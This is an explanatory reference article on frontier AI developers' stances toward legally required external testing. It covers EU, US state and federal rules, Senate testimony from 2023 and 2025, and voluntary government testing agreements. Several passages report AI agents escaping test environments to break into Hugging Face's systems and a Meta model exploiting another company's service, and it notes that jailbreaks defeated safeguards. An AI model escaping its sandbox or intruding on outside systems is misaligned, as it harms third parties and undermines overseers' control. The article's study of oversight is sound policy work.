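# Where frontier AI developers stand on legally required external testing

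## What a legal requirement for external testing contains, and where one exists

External testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means examination of the model by people who do not work for the company that built it. It includes hands-on tests of what the model can do and audits of how its developer handles risk. For most of the history of large AI models, developers have decided whether to let outsiders in, and on what terms. Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed requiring external testing by law, and a few of those proposals have passed. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

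Six of those companies dominate the debate. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone could download. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Microsoft trains some of its own models and sells access to other companies' models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud service.

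### Why a law might require outside testers

A developer knows its own model best and also gains the most from releasing it. Researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI, say companies should not "grade their own homework", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that some firms are under such competitive pressure that they may well sell products they have not tested enough, as reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

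Developers can also miss problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen told reporters in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. Firms may have done more testing than they reported.

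The objections are mostly practical. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned clients in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that few people will qualify as auditors, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the industry. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), pointed out that a frank audit report can show regulators what to investigate and can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Outsiders with deep access could also leak trade secrets. These objections don't rule out a requirement, but each has influenced how legislators draft one.

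### Seven choices in drafting a requirement

Legislators who want to require external testing have to decide which developers the law covers, who does the testing, when, and with what access. They also have to decide what the public can read, what happens after a bad result, and which other laws the new one overrides.

Coverage usually depends on how much computation was used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and they reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the states' threshold (Grok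 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. By that count, the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI, but it is probably an undercount, because outside estimates depend on what developers disclose. The Illinois definition, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reproduces, also counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run.

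The main question about who does the testing is whether the developer chooses them. Under the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to appoint experts through an open call or directly from its scientific panel. The company under evaluation can object but cannot choose. The Commission must also consider any contract an expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could shrink the pool of experts, since many specialists learned to test frontier models by working with developers.

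A test can influence a model's release only if it happens beforehand. According to Cooley's summary, Vietnam's AI law requires independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The Illinois audit happens once a year regardless of when models are released, so a developer could release a model a week after one audit and have it in wide use for most of a year before the next.

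The EU regulation has the most detailed access rules of these laws. The Commission may ask for access to a model through its programming interface, its source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators try. An Illinois auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

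Illinois law requires the developer to post a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster both understand the law to give state officials the same redacted copy. If they are right, the attorney general initially sees no more of the report than the public does. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

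The consequences of a bad result are milder in Illinois than in the EU. An Illinois auditor lists each material deviation and recommends improvements. The attorney general can then sue a developer that has not followed its own published framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No official can block a model because of the auditor's findings. The only bar on operating in Illinois applies to large developers without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. In the EU, the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal from the market.

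Illinois preempts, or displaces, local law by barring its cities from regulating frontier models. It also defers in part to federal law, by letting a developer comply with a federal regime instead if that regime imposes equivalent or stricter duties and includes independent audits. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would have preempted state laws on the development of models for three years but left state laws on their use in place, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

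### Evaluation and audit

"External testing" can refer to either an independent evaluation or a compliance audit. In an independent evaluation, an outside body tests the model or assesses the risk it poses, and reaches its own conclusion. A compliance audit doesn't have to involve testing the model. An outside body checks whether the developer followed the law or its own safety framework, the published document in which the developer explains how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to release a model.

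A developer can pass an audit against its own framework with a model that fails a capability test, even if nobody lies. In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework commits it to a 200-question exam on dangerous biology before every launch. Staff give the exam, the model scores below the framework's limit, and a senior officer signs the release form. An auditor compares these records with the framework and finds that the developer kept every promise. An independent evaluator then spends two weeks with the same model, gives it a search tool, and gets it to talk a novice through a procedure that the exam did not cover. Conversely, a company with a harmless model would fail an audit if it skipped a review that its framework required.

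Commentary on the laws often blurs the difference between testing a model and auditing its developer. CSIS describes third-party evaluation as independent experts testing a model's performance, safety and vulnerabilities, and then lists SB 315 as a law that makes it a hard obligation. Morrison Foerster writes of "safety audits of frontier AI models". But the audit report required by the statute, as Latham & Watkins itemise it, consists of findings on compliance, deviations, internal controls, conflicts of interest and method, and none of these items requires the auditor to run the model. The official synopsis on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page lists third-party evaluations as a topic for the developer's framework and annual audits as a separate mandate.

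Cooley thinks the audits will have to go further and examine judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work in practice. That may happen, because an auditor assessing compliance in good faith would find it hard to ignore a safeguard that plainly failed. If a developer promises tests by outsiders in its framework, the auditor can also check that they took place, and the state can penalise the developer for skipping them. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides whether to promise those tests.

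Audits appeal to legislators because the statute and the framework give auditors a standard to check against. Evaluators would first have to agree on which tests matter and what score is too high, and the answers change with each generation of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends a version of the audit approach in which companies are trusted to design their own risk practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies have the means to check it. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

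### Five grades of requirement

Proposals differ on all seven choices at once, which makes them hard to compare. A rough scale helps:

1. No binding rule: the developer may invite outsiders or not.
2. Disclosure: the developer must state whether outsiders tested the model, and "no" is a lawful answer.
3. Compliance audit: an outside body periodically checks the developer against the law or its own framework.
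4. Independent evaluation: an outside body tests the model or assesses its risk, and its findings become public.
5. Blocking evaluation: an authority can stop, delay or reverse a release because of what an evaluation found.

This ordering was devised for this reference, and no statute uses it. It ranks requirements by how far an outsider's judgement of a model can bind the developer. A higher grade doesn't necessarily mean more safety, since a regulator could learn more from a thorough audit than from a hurried evaluation. A law at one grade also doesn't necessarily include everything in the grades below it.

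### The law in December 2026

| Law | What it provides on external testing | Status | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: developers' duties | Developers must evaluate their models; the text names no outside tester | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1, though the Commission's technology chief disagrees |
| EU AI Act: Commission's powers | The Commission may evaluate a model and seek its restriction or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 5, at the Commission's discretion |
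| EU code of practice | External evaluation, with two exceptions | Voluntary | Closest to 4 in content, for signatories only |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of any use of outside evaluators | In force since 1 January 2026 | 2 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure of any use of outside evaluators | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 2 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 3 |
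| United Kingdom | No statutory requirement; testing by agreement | No statute | 1 |
| US federal law | No statutory requirement; testing by agreement | None enacted | 1 |

The three state laws all address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California and New York require only disclosure, although legislators in both states considered requiring outside testing before dropping the idea. Developers there must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

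According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois has the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits, and Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verifiers. The Illinois requirement begins in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. So as of December 2026, none of these state laws yet requires a developer to give an outside tester or auditor access to a frontier model or its records.

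Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates models before release under agreements with developers, and a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace this voluntary system with federal duties. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also relies on companies to cooperate with its testing.

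### The European Commission's powers

The EU is the hardest to classify because the AI Act places modest duties on developers but gives the regulator substantial powers. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* page doesn't specify who must do the evaluation. CSIS concludes that internal evaluation is enough, but Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models.

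Virkkunen's description fits the code of practice better. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for external evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. The disagreement matters most for a developer that has not signed the code. Under CSIS's reading, such a company could meet Article 55 with only in-house testing, but under Virkkunen's it would need some external testing.

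The Commission's own powers work in steps, starting with demands for information, which it has already made. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests covered independent external evaluation, among other subjects. The companies replied, and in November, while the AI Office was still analysing the answers, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, ECO reported.

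According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to check compliance when documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. Article 92 does not require anyone to publish the findings, so an evaluation could lead to a recall without the public seeing the results.

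According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid these requests by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this public mention of recalls new.

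Developers that violate these requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. In Illinois, the same company would face at most $1 million for a first violation.

These powers put the Act at the top of the scale, but no developer has to pass an outside test before releasing a model in Europe. The Commission has to decide to use its powers, and whether it can do so before a release is unsettled. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* article, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official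 took the view that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

The July regulation gives the Commission one tool it could use earlier. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it may order interim measures that keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. But it needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and a worrying test result would not be enough by itself.

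## What developers told Congress and the White House, 2023 to 2025

No law in Europe or the United States requires a developer to pass an outside test before it releases a frontier model. In 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each told the Senate that at least some models should have to pass one. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI came out in favour of federal audits in 2026, and Anthropic has since published detailed proposals of its own.

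### Altman's licensing agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government "might consider" a mix of licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

Altman became much more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms. He said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He would set safety standards, including specific tests a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He would also require audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

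The licence would make the tests enforceable, because an agency could put a company out of business for ignoring a failed test. Senator Lindsey Graham asked about that power, and Altman replied that an agency should clearly have it.

The experts Altman proposed would have judged whether the model itself met stated safety thresholds, including percentage scores on particular questions. The auditors Illinois will require from 2028 will not do this. Altman called his proposal an audit, but it is closer to an independent evaluation.

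Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do in 2023. He said that might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest but that he would prefer one based on capabilities. He gave the examples of a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. Companies below the line, including start-ups and open-source projects, would face lighter rules.

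Altman asked for strict regulation of OpenAI's future models, but how strict it would be depended on a threshold that nobody had yet written. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, because a smaller company might not manage a burden that OpenAI could handle. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside him and backed safety reviews before release, agreed and warned of regulatory capture, in which rules do little except keep small competitors out. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators. She told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was needed, but later in the hearing she told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised one.

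### Amodei's mandatory tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the same subcommittee in July 2023 for compulsory tests without a licensing requirement. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) compared the AI models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He wrote that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests during development and again before release. He also wanted checkpoints during training, so that developers would find dangerous capabilities before training went too far.

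Several AI companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would test their models voluntarily. Amodei wanted Congress to require the tests "for all models" and bar deployment of any model that did not meet the standard, whereas Altman's proposal exempted less capable models. Amodei also accepted the possible delay more openly than the other witnesses, writing that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

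Amodei's urgency came from six months of work with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI systems could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause harm with biology. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, he saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

He was less definite about who should do the testing. He thought it natural for third parties and government to take the lead on national security risks, and he suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, oversee the process. Developers could still run most of the tests themselves under NIST's supervision. He also didn't name an authority that would stop a company from releasing a model that failed. His testimony is therefore strong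 evidence that Anthropic wanted binding tests in 2023, but weaker evidence that it wanted outsiders to conduct all of them.

Amodei also raised the best objection to his own plan, writing that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that it was hard to know everything a model might do wrong without first deploying it widely. A model could therefore pass every required test and still do harm after release. To address this, he proposed public funding for research on measurement.

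### Smith's gate

By September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had a framework for legislation. According to GeekWire, it would have set up an independent oversight body and required companies developing AI for high-risk applications to register and obtain a licence. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told the subcommittee on 12 September that Microsoft supported the framework.

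His spoken remarks strongly suggested that he thought a regulator should be able to hold back a product. According to Quartz (2023), he called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk situations and said a company could not make a model or application available "until you pass through that gate". KUOW reported that he also compared AI to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies as safe before an airline can buy it.

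The detailed proposals in Smith's (2023) written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, put more of the work on companies. They concentrated on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Developers would have to build in "safety brakes" that can detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. Organisations deploying such a system would have to test it periodically and prove they could operate the brakes. The system could run only in licensed data centres. None of these steps requires an outside tester. For federal contractors, Smith suggested starting with self-attestation, in which a company declares that it has followed standards based on NIST's guidance on AI risk.

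Smith's aircraft comparison and his infrastructure plan give different impressions of how much outsiders would examine. A licensing body might have required independent tests, but Smith left those details to Congress. Microsoft had a commercial stake in the details. As a large cloud provider, it would have needed licences for its own data centres. But Smith also proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to use licensed cloud services, which would have helped any provider big enough to qualify.

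### The Commerce Committee hearing of May 2025

Altman and Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking the Biden administration's AI policy, which he said had laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and regulatory certifications. He said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Altman, the first witness to speak, said he found Cruz's remarks inspiring.

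In an exchange that made headlines, a senator asked Altman, in loaded terms, how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Both quotations come from a machine-made transcript by Coconote.

Some accounts overstated Altman's answer. Tech Policy Press, for example, summarised him as rejecting proposals that would require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out", but he had answered a narrower question about government permission. A law could require a developer to vet its models, or to hire outsiders to do so, without making it wait for that permission. The senator's premise was also doubtful, because the EU's AI Act has no approval process for general-purpose models.

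Senator Maria Cantwell then asked the witnesses whether the country needed standards from NIST. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," while Smith said yes (Cantwell, 2025, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*). Smith's answer kept Microsoft in favor of common standards, which any serious testing requirement would need. But a company can support standards and still oppose a duty to meet them before release, so Smith neither repeated nor withdrew what he had said in 2023 about such a duty.

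### Whether Altman reversed himself

Journalists covering the hearing saw a clear change in Altman's position. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted his rejection of prior approval with his earlier support for licensing, and Fortune (2025) called his new testimony "worlds away" from the old.

| | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent experts, in addition to the company and a licensing agency | His "disastrous" answer did not address this |
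| When | Before deployment, with some standards to meet before training | Opposed a government approval process before release |
| Blocking power | Models must pass set tests; the agency can revoke a licence | Opposed |
| Which models | Those above a future capability threshold | No threshold mentioned in the exchange |

Altman did reverse his position on whether an agency should have the power to block models. Having an agency license developers and bar models that fail its tests is a form of prior approval. He could have told the senator that he opposed a heavy-handed version and still wanted a light one for the most dangerous models, but he did not make that distinction in the exchange.

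His 2023 plan was for future systems, so opposing approval for the models of 2025 need not contradict it. But he did not say that the threshold still lay ahead, which weakens this defence. Models had become more capable since 2023, and by the logic of his earlier testimony that should have made licensing more relevant. In 2023 he had also listed falling behind China among the dangers of regulation. By 2025 that risk was central to the discussion, and he was asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

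The case for a reversal on independent audits is much weaker. Altman proposed them separately from the licence in 2023, and the question that drew his "disastrous" answer in 2025 did not mention them. OpenAI's later support for federal audits is therefore compatible with that answer, although it falls short of what he asked for in 2023.

Why Altman changed his position is harder to establish. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who notes that the Senate's own discussion had moved from reining AI in to building it out. The newsletter also includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That is plausible given how Cruz opened the hearing, but an outside observer could not easily tell whether Altman had changed his mind or was adapting to a different audience.

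### Testimony, submissions and interviews as evidence

Senators swore in the witnesses at the 2023 hearing where Altman appeared, and a photograph published by Fox News shows Amodei taking the oath that July. The official record of the 2025 hearing shows no oath between Cruz's introduction of Altman and the start of Altman's statement. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution, so sworn testimony is good evidence on matters of fact, such as Altman's statement that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. An oath adds much less weight to policy positions, because Altman could sincerely favour licensing in 2023 and oppose it in 2025, and neither statement obliged OpenAI to support a particular bill.

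Live questioning lets a senator press for detail, which a prepared text does not. Without Kennedy's question, the transcript would contain Altman's vague "might consider" but no list of what the agency should do.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all sent the White House submissions in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI policy. A written submission is usually a better guide than testimony to what a company as a whole wants, because its lawyers and policy staff can agree on every word and attach conditions, such as federal preemption of state laws in return for cooperation with government testers. Google, Anthropic and Meta had no witness at the May hearing, and the answers Altman and Smith gave there do not show what their companies had written two months earlier. Only the submissions can show whether each company offered voluntary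 testing or accepted a binding duty, and what it wanted in exchange.

Remarks in interviews deserve the least weight, because the speaker can be casual and nobody has to reconcile them with the company's lobbying. The 2023 hearing included an example about liability rather than testing. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Senator Dick Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that the law does not cover generative AI, and asked what lesson it held for AI. Altman, now under oath, said he didn't yet know exactly what the right answer was.

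## Voluntary testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testers in exchange for protection from state rules under federal law. A few developers had already agreed to let CAISI and UK AISI test models before release. In 2026 the Trump administration extended the voluntary approach with more agreements, an executive order and a White House accord.

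### How an agreement works

Developers and the institutes negotiate terms for sharing models and information, and can renegotiate them when priorities change. By May 2026, CAISI had rewritten its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The developer then gives the institute access to a model. Under the US agreements, this can happen before release, after it, or both. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers can assess how well the refusals work, but not what information the model could provide without them. Someone who stole the model or found a way around the refusals would get that information.

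CAISI's evaluators look for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. Some of the work can take place in classified facilities.

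After the tests, the developer decides what to do about the findings. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". If evaluators find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, the developer can add a safeguard, delay the launch or release the model unchanged, and CAISI has no power to stop the release. In May 2026, CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed a bill to establish it, according to Tom's Hardware.

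The public may learn very little about the testing. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, but did not name the models or give any results. A developer that dislikes the arrangement can stop supplying models, or stay in and supply them too late for the tests to influence the launch.

These tests are independent evaluations because government staff examine the model itself. American developers can refuse them, but Illinois will require the largest ones to undergo compliance audits.

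### From summit pledges to signed agreements

The agreements grew out of looser promises to the White House. In July 2023 seven companies promised to test their models before release and to have independent experts do part of the testing, but each company could choose the experts and the tests. The seven included every developer compared here except xAI, which Musk had launched only that month.

At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release, but they signed no contracts for access to particular models. Britain launched its institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own the same week.

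At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including all six developers, also promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The companies promised only to take outside testing into account where appropriate.

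OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. The US and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. They examined the models' biological and cyber capabilities and their skill at software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions) usually defeated the safeguards built into the model.

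The institutes published that finding about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Jailbreaks worked on most models at the time, and a developer can add other protections around a model, so the result doesn't show that the release was reckless. But Anthropic alone decided whether the weakness mattered, whereas an agency would have had a say under the licensing system Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

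On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* said they built on earlier partnerships with the same three companies, but MeriTalk identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the dates better.

The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had prompted the administration to consider mandatory reviews before release. The three companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the timing is weak evidence that they signed to avoid a mandate. Microsoft reached a similar agreement with UK AISI. Fox Business quoted Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as calling rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems".

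### Who has signed

| Developer | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Agreement with the US institute | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes, as Google | May 2026 | Signed, as Google |
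| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | May 2026 | Did not sign |
| xAI | No | Yes | May 2026 | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None as of 24 June 2026 | Signed |

When CAISI announced the May agreements, Tom's Hardware reported that all five major American frontier laboratories now took part in voluntary testing before release, a count that left out Meta. In June the White House pressed Meta to submit its models, and the company replied that it hoped to sign an agreement soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Sabah's *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*, a Turkish report drawing on Reuters, described Meta as the only large developer without an agreement to share its models with the federal government. Whether Meta has since signed is unclear.

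Meta does use outside testers of its own choosing. In August it disclosed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test by Irregular, a private firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for Meta. Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that Irregular had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access by mistake. Irregular denied that the model had escaped from a secure test environment. As the episode shows, a law requiring external testing would also need to set standards for the testers.

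### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay followed reported calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before publication, and the final order reduced this to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

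Under the order, the National Security Agency first runs classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer, if participating, for up to 30 days of early access. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can also receive the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A clearinghouse lets participants share the vulnerabilities they discover.

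Accounts of the order disagree about when the 30 days begin. Newsday (2026) described a review of up to a month before public release, but in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu counts the days back from the first release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 June and release it to the public on 1 July, the government could get it on 1 June by Newsday's account, the same day as the partners, but on 2 May by Liu's, a month before any other outsider.

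Developers can decline to take part. The order expressly disclaims any intention to create a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It also makes access to what developers hand over subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

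The arrangement may become less voluntary over time. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned that the review periods, trusted partners and clearinghouse could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". For example, a bank or power company might come to prefer models that have been through the review, and a developer that stayed out would then lose business even though staying out was legal.

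Liu's main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards because these centres don't depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Her criticism applies to government testing in general, since outsiders cannot check the work of even a tester independent of the company if the methods and the threshold are secret.

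The administration has kept the detailed rules secret as well. It finalised the testing framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

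Developers know more about the framework than the public does, because the White House invited companies including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss it in early August. Officials told developers that it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Pardesi and Dey gave Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples. The exemption is strange if the framework is meant to find dangerous capabilities before release. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

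### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a short document that committed the executives' companies to outside scrutiny of their safety controls. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and drafted the text. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

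The accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

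The third layer is closer to a compliance audit than to an independent evaluation, because the outsider examines controls that the company designed. A thorough evaluator might attack the model to see whether the monitoring catches it, but a less thorough one could review records and interview staff. The company can choose between these approaches because the accord says "auditor" or "evaluator". The accord also doesn't specify when the assessment should happen. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

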